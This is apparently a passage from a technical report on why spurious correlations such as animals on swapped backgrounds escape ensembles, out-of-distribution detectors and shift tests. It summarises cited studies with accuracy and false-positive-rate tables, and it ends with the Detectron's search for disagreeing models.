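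Hidayat varied the number of backgrounds per digit from 1 to 64. Each background appeared with only one digit in every case, but more backgrounds made the shortcut harder to learn. One test exchanged the sets of backgrounds between digits, so that a 3 might appear on a background that had always gone with a 7. The other test used photographs that the networks had never seen. The table gives the accuracy of LeNet, a small image network.

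| Backgrounds per digit | Backgrounds in the test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exchanged between digits | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Exchanged between digits | 71.3% | 88.4% |

Averaging can correct a mistake only if some members don't make it. With four backgrounds per digit, averaging helped far more on new backgrounds than on exchanged ones, as we would expect if the members mostly share a background rule and their predictions are arbitrary when the background is unfamiliar. Hidayat warns that the two tests are not directly comparable, because new photographs also change the distribution of backgrounds.

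With eight backgrounds per digit, the ensemble helped on conflict inputs even though the correlation was complete. The share of answers that matched the background's usual digit fell from 26.9% with one network to 16.3% with the ensemble of eight. The ensemble's share and its accuracy add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds when Hidayat exchanged the sets. Those pictures were aligned inputs, so the true rate of background errors was lower.

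With very few backgrounds per digit, nearly all answers followed the background, and adding networks to the ensemble did not help. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, a single network was already right more than 91% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Ensembling therefore helped most when the shortcut was learnable but not so easy that every network relied on it.

The benefit of ensembling also depended on the training loss. The figures in the table come from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, single networks with eight backgrounds per digit scored about 38% on exchanged backgrounds, and an ensemble of eight scored about 37%. The largest gain from ensembling with cross-entropy, at any number of backgrounds, was 5.3 percentage points.

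Larger networks could memorise more backgrounds. With eight backgrounds per digit, one of them scored 13% on the exchanged backgrounds, compared with 71.3% for LeNet. The dataset was artificial, and Hidayat measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction, not how often the members disagreed on a single picture.

### Low variation as a warning sign

If an easy shortcut makes networks agree, unusually consistent results may be suspicious. Lal-Trehan Estrada, Sheth and colleagues use this idea in *Ensemble Variability as a Signal of Confounding in Medical Imaging Models* (2026). A confounder here is a hidden factor linked to the diagnosis in the data, which lets a model predict the diagnosis without learning to recognise the disease.

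They took two medical datasets, one for detecting diabetic eye disease and one for detecting brain tumours, and created versions of each with increasingly strong confounders. For each version, they compared the models' AUC scores on the training, validation and test data. As the confounding became stronger, the scores converged and varied less. They then applied the method to a stroke dataset in which they suspected hidden confounders.

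This reverses the usual reading of an ensemble, which treats agreement as reassuring. The method does not require a description of the confounder, but users must still identify the samples it might affect. Networks will also agree on an easy task with no confounder, so consistent scores do not always indicate one. The method could therefore prompt someone to inspect a dataset, but it does not identify the images on which two rules conflict.

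### When the seed matters

Networks with different seeds can learn different rules when the rules are nearly tied, even under a complete correlation. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which they trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on a synthetic training set that fitted two generalisations. Some types made the same generalisation on every run. In others, some copies strongly preferred one generalisation and the rest strongly preferred the other, so an ensemble of those networks would probably have revealed the conflict.

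A small ensemble benefits only when training is fairly likely to produce either hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues also mention a study by Liška and colleagues, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining learned steps in new ways. A small number succeeded on the new combinations, but most failed, so five networks picked at random would probably all have failed.

Networks can also disagree when the correlation is incomplete. Training examples that contradict the shortcut keep the loss from vanishing, so training still pushes the network toward the intended feature, but how much of it the network learns may depend on the seed. An incomplete correlation is not enough to guarantee disagreement, since all 100 copies of BERT failed on nearly all of the passive sentences.

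When the cue is missing, the members can disagree even though they all rely on the same feature. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), the members converge and stop disagreeing if the training objective completely determines the predictor. If the data leave some directions of the weights undetermined, as in the linear example, the disagreement reflects the members' random starting values in those directions.

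For a linear model, the paper compares this variation with the uncertainty of a Bayesian who has a normal prior over the weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α and the prior has a standard deviation of τ, then

ensemble variance = (α/τ)² × Bayesian variance.

With τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small when α = 0.1 and 100 times too large when α = 10. An engineer could therefore change how much an ensemble disagrees by changing the starting weights, without learning anything new about which rules fit the data.

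In the earlier seed calculations, the same random variation could change the label of the cow against the blank wall but not that of the desert cow. So if an ensemble's networks disagree about uncoloured zeros, that is poor evidence that they would disagree about a red 7.

### Accuracy across runs and a warning on one input

In the studies of BERT, the most striking differences between seeds are in accuracy on a known group of inputs, such as sentences with the subject and object swapped. Measuring these differences requires labels and choosing which group to test, so a user with five networks and one unlabelled sentence cannot do it.

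Networks that differ greatly in accuracy must disagree. If one copy of BERT gets 66% of the exchanged sentences right and another gets none right, they disagree on at least 66% of them. But the user's five networks may all come from the low end of this accuracy range. Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree. The 50 ImageNet networks had almost identical accuracy, but two of them differed on about one ordinary picture in six.

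Some of the variation in accuracy is also noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a standard BERT model on a paraphrase task. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error was 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. Noise of this size could not explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it could explain many smaller differences between seeds.

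Engineers also can't simply keep the best seed. In the same BERT experiment, the top 15% of runs on the validation data were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied a different property, whether a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input leave its label unchanged. Seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another for networks trained on handwritten digits, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but the correlation was as low as 31.1% for networks trained on pictures of frost on Mars.

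Even when ensemble members disagree about conflict inputs, this can be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Suppose a user runs two copies of BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs, 100 of which have the subject and object exchanged. The copies would disagree on at most about 31 of those 100, and on roughly 680 of the other 9,900 if those resemble ordinary MultiNLI pairs. At most about 4% of the pairs flagged for disagreement would then be conflicts of this kind. Flagging the others could still be useful, since many would contain ordinary errors, but the user could not tell from the score which flags came from a rival rule.

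## Why out-of-distribution detectors pass conflict inputs

Confidence and disagreement depend on the labels that trained networks give, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to check whether an input could have come from the training distribution. The cow in the desert could not have, so a perfect detector would flag it. But real detectors reduce a picture to a single score, and a cow on sand can score about the same as a camel on sand.

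Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary test pictures. Researchers then measure the share of outliers it also accepts, which they call the false positive rate at 95% recall. A "positive" in this field is a picture that the detector accepts as familiar. A lower rate is better, and a detector that flagged pictures at random would have a rate of 95%.

The linear example shows how the main families of detectors differ. Suppose background and shape vary independently around their usual strengths of 3 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each detector's threshold flags 5% of ordinary pictures. The table gives the share of desert cows each detector would flag. A higher score means a more familiar picture.

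| Detector | Score | Desert cows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | max_k p_k | 35% |
| Energy | log Σ_k exp(z_k) | 35% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with background and shape | −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | 96% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with background only | The same | 5% |
| Density model that learns which animal goes with which background | log p | 96% |
| Density model that treats the two as independent | log p + log p(shape) | 5% |

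A detector that flags 5% of desert cows treats them exactly like ordinary pictures.

### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for later detectors to beat. They noted that softmax rarely assigns equal probabilities to the classes on unfamiliar inputs, because small changes in the class scores can change the probabilities a lot.

The energy score also reflects how large the class scores are overall. Scores of 10 and 0 give the same confidence as scores of 5 and −5, about 99.995%, but the energy score is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. If training pictures usually produce a score near 10 for one class, an energy threshold can flag a picture with weaker evidence even when a confidence threshold would accept it.

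The sand in the desert picture is as clear as in any picture of a camel, so the evidence isn't weak. When the two class scores are always equal and opposite, as we can assume in the linear example, energy ranks pictures in the same order as confidence. Both flag 35% of desert cows because the linear classifier still gives shape a third as much weight as the background. For the two-layer classifier, which gives shape almost no weight, the figure is about 5%.

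### Distances in the representation

Another family of detectors uses the network's representation, the list of numbers h in its last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from h to the average representation μ_c of each class c. It scales this distance using the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much pictures vary within a class, so the result is in standard deviations. In the example, the desert cow has a camel's usual background, but its shape is 2 units from a camel's, or 4 standard deviations. Its squared distance is 16, while only 5% of ordinary pictures have a squared distance above 6.

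Nearest-neighbour detectors do without class averages. Their score is

−‖h − h_(k)‖,

where h_(k) is the k-th closest training picture. With enough training pictures, this would flag nearly the same share of desert cows in the example.

Both results require the representation to contain the animal's shape. A network that has learned the background rule does not need shape to fit its training data, so its representation may omit shape. If it does, the desert cow has the same representation as a camel on sand, so it lies inside the camel cluster and no distance formula can separate the two. If the representation keeps both features, the desert cow lies between the clusters, and a detector can flag it.

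The two-layer classifier is an intermediate case. Its first layer multiplies the background by about 1.8 and the shape by about 0.12, which puts the camel on sand at (5.5, 0.12) and the desert cow at (5.5, −0.12). These points are 0.24 apart, while the camels and the cows on grass are about 11 apart. The Mahalanobis distance can still detect the smaller gap in principle, because the variation in shape has shrunk by the same factor as the gap. But if some other property of the pictures adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the same coordinate, the gap falls below one standard deviation. A nearest-neighbour detector does not rescale the coordinates, so it detects the gap only if ordinary pictures are much less than 0.24 from their nearest neighbours.

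In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs, a new class. The network had not needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

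The information may survive in earlier layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) shows that in one large image network, the known classes separate more clearly with depth, but unfamiliar images overlap more with familiar ones at the last layer. Adding a score for an image's path through all the layers to a variant of the Mahalanobis score lowered the false positive rate in 150 of 160 comparisons. A detector that uses earlier layers might therefore pick up an animal's shape that the last layer has lost, but these tests used unfamiliar classes and datasets, not familiar animals on swapped backgrounds.

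### Density models

A density model learns how probable each picture is under the training distribution. It doesn't use labels, so its training doesn't reward ignoring the animal. A perfect density model would assign zero probability to a cow on sand in the example with clear-cut features, and would flag nearly all desert cows even when the features vary.

A real density model may learn which parts are common without learning which ones go together. In the training pictures, half the animals are cows and half are camels, and half the backgrounds are grass and half are sand. A model that treats animal and background as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. It therefore assigns the desert cow the same probability as the camel on sand, even though it has correctly learned how common each animal and each background is.

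Even if the model assigns a lower probability to the odd combination, ordinary variation between images can hide the difference. Suppose it assigns a cow on sand a probability a million times lower than a camel on sand, which lowers the log-probability by about 20 bits. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and at 3 bits each it needs about 9,200 bits in total. A 1% change in the amount of fine detail shifts that total by about 92 bits, so a smooth desert with a cow can easily score higher than a rough one with a camel. Averaging over a batch could reduce this variation, but a detector for single pictures can't average. This argument is theoretical, and how much the problem matters in practice depends on the model.

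Experiments show that a low density score is an unreliable sign of a new distribution. Li and colleagues report that normalizing flows, a type of density model, did not get consistently better at separating faces from CIFAR-10 pictures as the likelihoods they assigned to ordinary faces rose. The researchers also fitted normal distributions to the representations of ImageNet classes. Detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one that described the training data less well.

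In another of their examples, each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs and outliers both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. Using the true density of the ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives 92%, because it always assigns a higher density to the smaller of two numbers. The best detector depends on where the outliers are, and the training distribution does not contain that information.

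### Empty backgrounds

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) measured how spurious correlations affect OOD detectors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds and varied the share of birds in each class that appeared on their usual background. At 0.5, the background is uninformative about the label, and at 0.9 it indicates the right label for nine birds in ten.

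They tested an energy detector on scenes of land or water without a bird, and on unrelated pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% recall, and the last column averages this rate over three sets of unrelated pictures.

| Share of birds on their usual background | Familiar background, no bird | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.2% |
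| 0.7 | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The detector accepted most of the empty scenes, and the classifier labelled 93.9% of those with water as waterbirds. Similarly, when grey hair mostly occurred with men in training, the classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

The increase for empty scenes is less certain than the high overall rate. It is 14.5 percentage points, nearly all of it between 0.5 and 0.7, and the standard deviation across only four runs was 12 to 13 points. Detection of unrelated pictures worsened even more, and the trend recurred on other datasets, which makes a real effect more likely. But the detector accepted about 60% of the empty scenes even when the background did not predict the label, so spurious correlation cannot fully explain why it accepts them.

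Changing the score helped much more with unrelated pictures than with empty scenes. At a correlation of 0.7, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 0.8% of unrelated pictures, compared with 47.5% for softmax confidence. For empty scenes, the rates were 69.4% for Mahalanobis and 74.7% for softmax confidence. The best of the five detectors on Waterbirds compares statistics from many layers, and it still accepted 58.3% of empty scenes.

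Ming and colleagues prove that if a classifier uses the background at all, it can reach any level of confidence on inputs with only background features. In the linear example, empty sand has a logit of 9, compared with 10 for a camel on sand.

Unlike the cow in the desert, an empty scene has no correct class, so a classifier should not label it as either bird. Ming and colleagues restrict OOD detection to inputs outside the known classes. They treat known objects in new surroundings as a separate problem, generalisation, in which the classifier should give the right answer. By their definition, a detector is right to accept a waterbird on land. Their training sets also contain such birds.

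Their false positive rates therefore do not measure how often a detector would miss a conflict input, and the two rates can be quite different. If the representation in the linear example keeps both features, the Mahalanobis detector flags 96% of desert cows but only about 42% of empty deserts, because a cow's shape is further from a camel's than the absence of any animal is. If the representation keeps only the background, the detector flags 5% of each.

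### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that no new scoring formula will fix OOD detectors that rely on ordinary classifiers. Output scores measure uncertainty about the label and distance scores measure how unusual a representation is, but neither is the probability that an input came from another distribution. Training a classifier only on known classes also doesn't reward it for learning features that separate those classes from everything else.

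ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply support the claim about uncertainty. Networks were unsure about these pictures, although they came from the training distribution, and output scores separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also often confident about outliers. Across 14 models, output-based detectors accepted more than 60% of outliers as in-distribution on average at the usual threshold.

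To estimate the best result a detector could get from a network's representations, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate those of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using examples of both. The classifier made errors on difficult outliers, which suggests that the network had lost some of the information needed to detect them. The Mahalanobis score, a distance score, did worse than the classifier, mainly because it included many directions that were irrelevant to the outliers. Choosing the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

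Irrelevant directions can also hide a conflict input. In two dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 96% of desert cows. Suppose instead that the representation has 512 independent directions, the size of a ResNet-18's last layer before the class scores, and the desert cow is unusual only in shape. Its shape still adds 16 to the squared distance, but ordinary pictures now have an average squared distance of 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the detector flags only about 13% of desert cows. Measuring shape alone would work much better, but someone would have to know to check shape.

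Li and colleagues then consider several proposed remedies:

- **Larger models and more data.** Detection improves slowly with scale. The largest model they tested, which its developers had pretrained on internet-scale data, still lost more than 5 percentage points of AUROC because some familiar and unfamiliar pictures had indistinguishable representations. The best detectors were further still from perfect.
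- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** As the training data grow, uncertainty about which model is right shrinks, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse with more data and approached that of a single model.
- **Outlier exposure.** Engineers add outliers to the training data and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. This helped with most new classes, but accuracy on known classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.
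- **An extra class for outliers.** A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as outliers also recognised bottles and cans as such, but not hamsters or mice.

The argument about ensembles applies less directly to a complete spurious correlation. In that case, more data do not settle the choice between the rules, and the problem is that all the ensemble members may learn the same rule.

Outlier exposure could help with the desert cow, but only if the outliers include images such as empty deserts. A network trained to be unsure about these can no longer use sand alone as evidence for "camel". *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) tries to produce such outliers automatically. The method alters the pixels that most influence the score for the correct class, which should destroy the object and leave the background intact. However, it finds these pixels using the network that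 is still being trained. If that network already relies on the background, the method may destroy the sand instead of the camel.

### How far the argument reaches

Later results support the claim about scale. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on networks including DINOv3-7B, a much larger image model than most in earlier comparisons. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, every combination that used an ordinary classifier accepted most of the outliers.

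Some apparent failures, however, are faults in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The supposed outliers were memos, which the training set also contained, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training set and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. He presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, since a benchmark error, unlike a missing feature, can be corrected.

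His corrected tests still found the gap they describe. A classifier with access to labelled outliers separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such labels did as well. These results come from an independent researcher's preprint, but they cover 19 settings and seven datasets.

Whether a detector has failed can also depend on what the user wants. Li and colleagues count it as a failure that a language model trained on MultiNLI accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI at the usual threshold. SNLI has the same task and three labels, but its sentences come from a different source. If the model answers these pairs correctly, many users would want it to accept them. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should handle changed inputs or flag them, and note that designers often build networks to ignore changes such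 as an object's position.

### Representations that keep the object

If dropped features are the main problem, a detector should work better with a network that learned them for another purpose. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide evidence for this. Their method, SPROD, is meant for spurious correlations that nobody has identified. It uses a pretrained network, without training it further on the new data, and has three steps:

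1. Average the representations in each class to get a prototype, and label every training picture by its nearest prototype.
2. Within each class, separate the correctly labelled pictures from those that step 1 confused with another class, and give each group its own prototype. The confused pictures should mostly be exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.
3. Assign each picture to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recompute the averages.

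The score for a new picture is the negative of its distance from the nearest prototype. Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on outliers that had a familiar spurious feature but belonged to no known class. The table gives some of the false positive rates.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 88.4% |
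| Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 96.0% | 39.0% | 73.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.8% | 94.4% | 42.5% | 58.4% |
| SPROD | 4.7% | 93.7% | 19.0% | 49.1% |

On Waterbirds, both SPROD and the simple nearest-neighbour detector caught about 95% of the empty scenes. On CelebA, where the outliers were bald men, neither did much better than flagging pictures at random. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for methods that use the representation. The dropped-feature explanation predicts this, because further training favours the features that separate the two Waterbirds classes.

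The same formula can give very different results with different networks. The Mahalanobis score accepted 69% of empty Waterbirds scenes in tests by Ming and colleagues, 49% in tests by Zohrabi and colleagues, and 94% in tests by Regmi. Softmax confidence did much better in Regmi's tests, accepting 60%. The studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark figure for a detector.

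SPROD might not warn about a conflict input. When the training data contain some waterbirds on land, step 2 gives them their own prototype, which makes the detector more likely to accept such birds. Zohrabi and colleagues intend this because they regard these birds as familiar and want the detector to flag only scenes without a known bird.

When a spurious correlation is complete, the training set contains no exceptions for SPROD to find. If step 1 labels every training picture correctly, SPROD keeps one prototype per class and scores the desert cow by its distance from the average camel or the average cow, whichever is closer. It can flag the picture if the pretrained representation places a cow on sand farther from camels on sand than ordinary camels are from each other. An engineer who wants this warning could therefore run the detector on a broadly pretrained network, even if the classifier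 is a different network that has learned only the background.

### Twenty-one detectors on fifty-six networks

The training method also affects which detector works best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. The outliers came from eight datasets, ranging from classes similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

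Average detection improved as classifiers' accuracy rose towards that of the standard network, about 76%, and then showed a very weak decline (rank correlation −0.08). This contradicts the common assumption that any gain in accuracy also improves detection. Some of the methods that raised accuracy, such as training on mixtures of two images, compressed the representation and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

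The particular pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network and worse on others, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to it. Softmax confidence ranked fairly low on average, although Li and colleagues describe it as still highly competitive.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors merely recognise pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence partly does, since it separated outliers from correctly classified familiar pictures with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% in both cases and could not distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones at all. Some detectors therefore measure unfamiliarity separately from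 uncertainty about the label, which partly answers the criticism by Li and colleagues.

A detector such as GRAM can therefore also be excellent at detecting new classes and still fail to flag a wrong answer from the classifier. All the outliers in this comparison lay outside the classes the networks had learned, so a high rank does not show how a detector would handle a known animal on the other animal's background. An engineer would have to test the detector on pictures such as cows on sand, using the particular network it will monitor.

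## How detecting a shift differs from detecting a conflict or the rule in use

An engineer who asks for a warning about cows in the desert may have any of three questions in mind.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Shift: do the new inputs come from a different distribution? | The training inputs and the new inputs |
| Conflict: do rules that fit the training data disagree on the new inputs? | The new inputs and the fitting set |
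| Rule in use: which rule does this classifier apply? | The classifier's behaviour |

Whether a shift has occurred doesn't depend on labels or a classifier. Whether equally fitting rules conflict depends on the training labels, because they determine which rules fit, but not on the particular classifier that training produced. The rule in use is a property of one classifier, and an engineer can investigate it before any new data arrive.

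### Cases in which the answers differ

When the farm's cameras start taking pictures at dusk, every picture is much darker than any in the training set, so almost any test for a shift would detect the change. But the animals still appear against their usual backgrounds, so the animal rule and the background rule still agree. The classifier may make more mistakes because the pictures are harder to read, but those mistakes don't come from a conflict between the two rules.

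Now suppose the light stays the same but the animals swap backgrounds, so that every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, in equal numbers. The two rules disagree on every picture, but several quantities that an engineer might monitor stay the same.

| Share of pictures | Training | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 50% | 50% |
| Grass backgrounds | 50% | 50% |
| Pictures that the background rule labels "cow" | 50% | 50% |
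| Cows on grass | 50% | 0% |

Separate tests on the first three rows would find nothing. A test on the joint distribution of animal and background could easily detect the swap, because the old combinations have disappeared. In the linear example, each feature keeps the same average and spread, and only the product of the two features changes, from positive for every training picture to negative for every new one.

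A classifier that follows the background gets every swapped picture wrong, and one that follows the animal gets every one right. The two rules conflict on these pictures whichever one the classifier learned, so a conflict alarm would be correct even if training happened to produce the intended rule and the classifier made no mistakes.

Disagreement between rules can reveal a shift. Two rules with zero training error never disagree on the training distribution, so if they disagree on any positive share of the new inputs, the distribution must have changed. The same holds for rules that each have a training error of up to ε if they disagree on more than 2ε of the new inputs. But a shift doesn't imply that the rules disagree, as the pictures taken at dusk show.

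Conflicts can also be too rare for a test to detect. If the mix rate is 1%, a batch of 200 new pictures has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no conflict inputs. On average, a batch contains two conflict inputs and 198 pictures that look like the training data.

### A divergence between pairs of rules

Learning theory has a measure that connects the shift question with the conflict question. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how well a classifier trained on one source of data will do on another source that has few labels or none. They avoided the most general distance between two distributions for two reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts changes that make no difference to any rule the classifier could learn. They used the HΔH-divergence instead, where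 H is the class of rules under consideration:

d = 2 × max over f, g in H of | P_train( f(x) ≠ g(x) ) − P_new( f(x) ≠ g(x) ) |.

It is twice the largest change, from the training data to the new data, in how often any two rules disagree.

A simpler measure, the H-divergence, compares how often a single rule returns a given label in the two datasets. It can miss the swapped animals. If H contains the straight lines through the origin from the linear example, every line that separates the classes at all has half of the training pictures and half of the swapped pictures on each side, so the H-divergence is zero. But the background rule and the shape rule agree on every training picture and disagree on every swapped one, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, the largest possible value.

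The definition allows any two rules in H, including rules that do badly on the training data. If we allow only pairs from the fitting set, it becomes a measure of conflict. For such a pair, the first probability in the formula is at most 2ε, which leaves

d/2 = max over f, g in F^ε of P_new( f(x) ≠ g(x) ), to within 2ε.

When ε is zero, half the restricted divergence equals the largest rate at which any two fitting rules disagree on the new data. If the animal rule and the background rule are the only candidates, that rate is the mix rate.

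The choice of rules affects the result for the dusk pictures but not for the swapped ones.

| Pairs that we allow | Half the divergence, dusk pictures | Half the divergence, swapped animals |
|---|---|---|
| Any rules, including "always cow" and "camel if the picture is dark" | 100% | 100% |
| The animal rule and the background rule | 0% | 100% |
| All fitting rules of a very flexible network | 100% | 100% |

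In the first row, "always cow" and "camel if the picture is dark" agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every dusk picture. Both get half the training pictures wrong, so restricting the pairs to the fitting set excludes them. But a very flexible network could learn to label the animal correctly by day and give the opposite label at dusk. That rule fits the training pictures perfectly, so the divergence goes back up to 100%. A conflict measure can therefore ignore a harmless shift only if something keeps such contrived rules out of the fitting set.

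Ben-David and colleagues used the divergence to bound a classifier's error on the new data. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, their result is

new error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ,

where λ is the smallest total error, training plus new, that any single rule in H achieves. For the swapped animals, λ is zero because the animal rule is always right, the training error is also zero, and d/2 is 1. The bound says that the error could be as high as 100%. This is the true error of a classifier that follows the background, but a classifier that follows the animal has the same bound and makes no errors. So even an exact value for the divergence would not tell an engineer which rule the classifier applies.

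### Tests for a change in the inputs

Practical shift tests usually don't use rival rules. A two-sample test compares a batch of training inputs with a batch of new ones and estimates how often two batches from the same distribution would differ at least as much. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class.

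Images contain too many numbers for most statistical tests to work well, so the researchers first compressed each image to a short list of numbers. The best method overall used the softmax outputs of an ordinary classifier as this list. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that the inputs can change while the compressed versions stay the same, but they speculate that this is exceedingly unlikely without an adversary. The swapped animals are a counterexample that requires no adversary. A classifier that relies only on the background returns the same distribution of outputs before and after the swap, so a test on its outputs will not detect the swap, no matter how many pictures it uses.

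A test on a classifier's outputs works worst for the classifiers that rely most heavily on the background. In the version of the linear example in which both features vary, the classifier gives the animal modest weight, and a confidence threshold for single pictures flagged 35% of desert cows. Comparing the confidence of 50 pictures of desert cows with that of ordinary pictures would reveal the shift almost every time, because averaging removes most of the variation. But the two-layer classifier gives the animal's shape so little weight that the same comparison would need more than 20,000 pictures.

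The tests also detected harmless shifts. In one dataset, the training images showed 100 objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new images showed the same objects from the other side. The test found a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which most people assume come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. This difference was also harmless, although the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion.

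Shifts that affected only a few images were much harder to detect.

| Share of new images altered | Shifts detected from 100 images | From 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% |

A mix rate of 1% is a tenth of the smallest share in this table. The researchers suggest that a detector for individual outliers may work better at such low rates, but these detectors also have difficulty with conflict inputs.

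To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the inputs that looked most typical of the new data. This requires correct labels for those inputs, but 100 to 1,000 times fewer than labelling the whole sample. A few labelled pictures of the swapped animals would be enough to show that a background classifier was failing and to settle the conflict between the two rules.

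### Tests that train models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, come closer to detecting a conflict. They call a covariate shift harmful if at least two models that do well on the training distribution are more likely to disagree with each other on the new data than on the old. The definition doesn't require labels for the new data or mistakes by the classifier in use, so the swapped animals count as harmful even for a classifier that follows the animal.

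Their test, the Detectron, searches for such models instead of waiting for random seeds to produce them:

1. Start with the classifier in use and a batch of unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train another model of the same kind to give the correct labels on the training data and to differ from the classifier on the new batch.
3. Remove the inputs on which it differs, and train a further model on the rest, up to a total of five models.
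4. Repeat the procedure many times with batches of held-out inputs from the training distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if the share of new inputs on which any model differs is higher than in 95% of the held-out batches.

The weight on disagreement is 1/(n + 1) for a batch of n new inputs. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts 50/51 as much as getting one training example right, so in principle the model never scores better by getting a training example wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues also stop the training if accuracy on held-out data falls by more than 5%.

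In the linear example, this test raises an alarm for the swapped animals but not for the dusk pictures. If dusk weakens both features equally, every line that fits the training pictures also gives the old labels at dusk, so no fitting model can disagree. For the swapped animals, the search can find the shape rule, which disagrees with the background rule on every picture in the batch. The search finds no disagreement on held-out training pictures, and this difference triggers the alarm.

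The researchers compared the Detectron with an ordinary ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds. The table shows how often each detected a real change in the data at a 5% false alarm rate. The tissue slides came from a different hospital, the photographs were newly collected pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the heart patients came from different countries.

| New data | Number of new examples | Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | Disagreement in the Detectron |
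|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 96% |
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 37% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 2% | 24% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 32% | 82% |

The tissue-slide classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at the new hospital, but disagreement between networks trained with different seeds hardly revealed the drop. A deliberate search found models that did well on the old slides but disagreed with each other on the new ones. We would expect this if the seeds sample only a small part of the fitting set.

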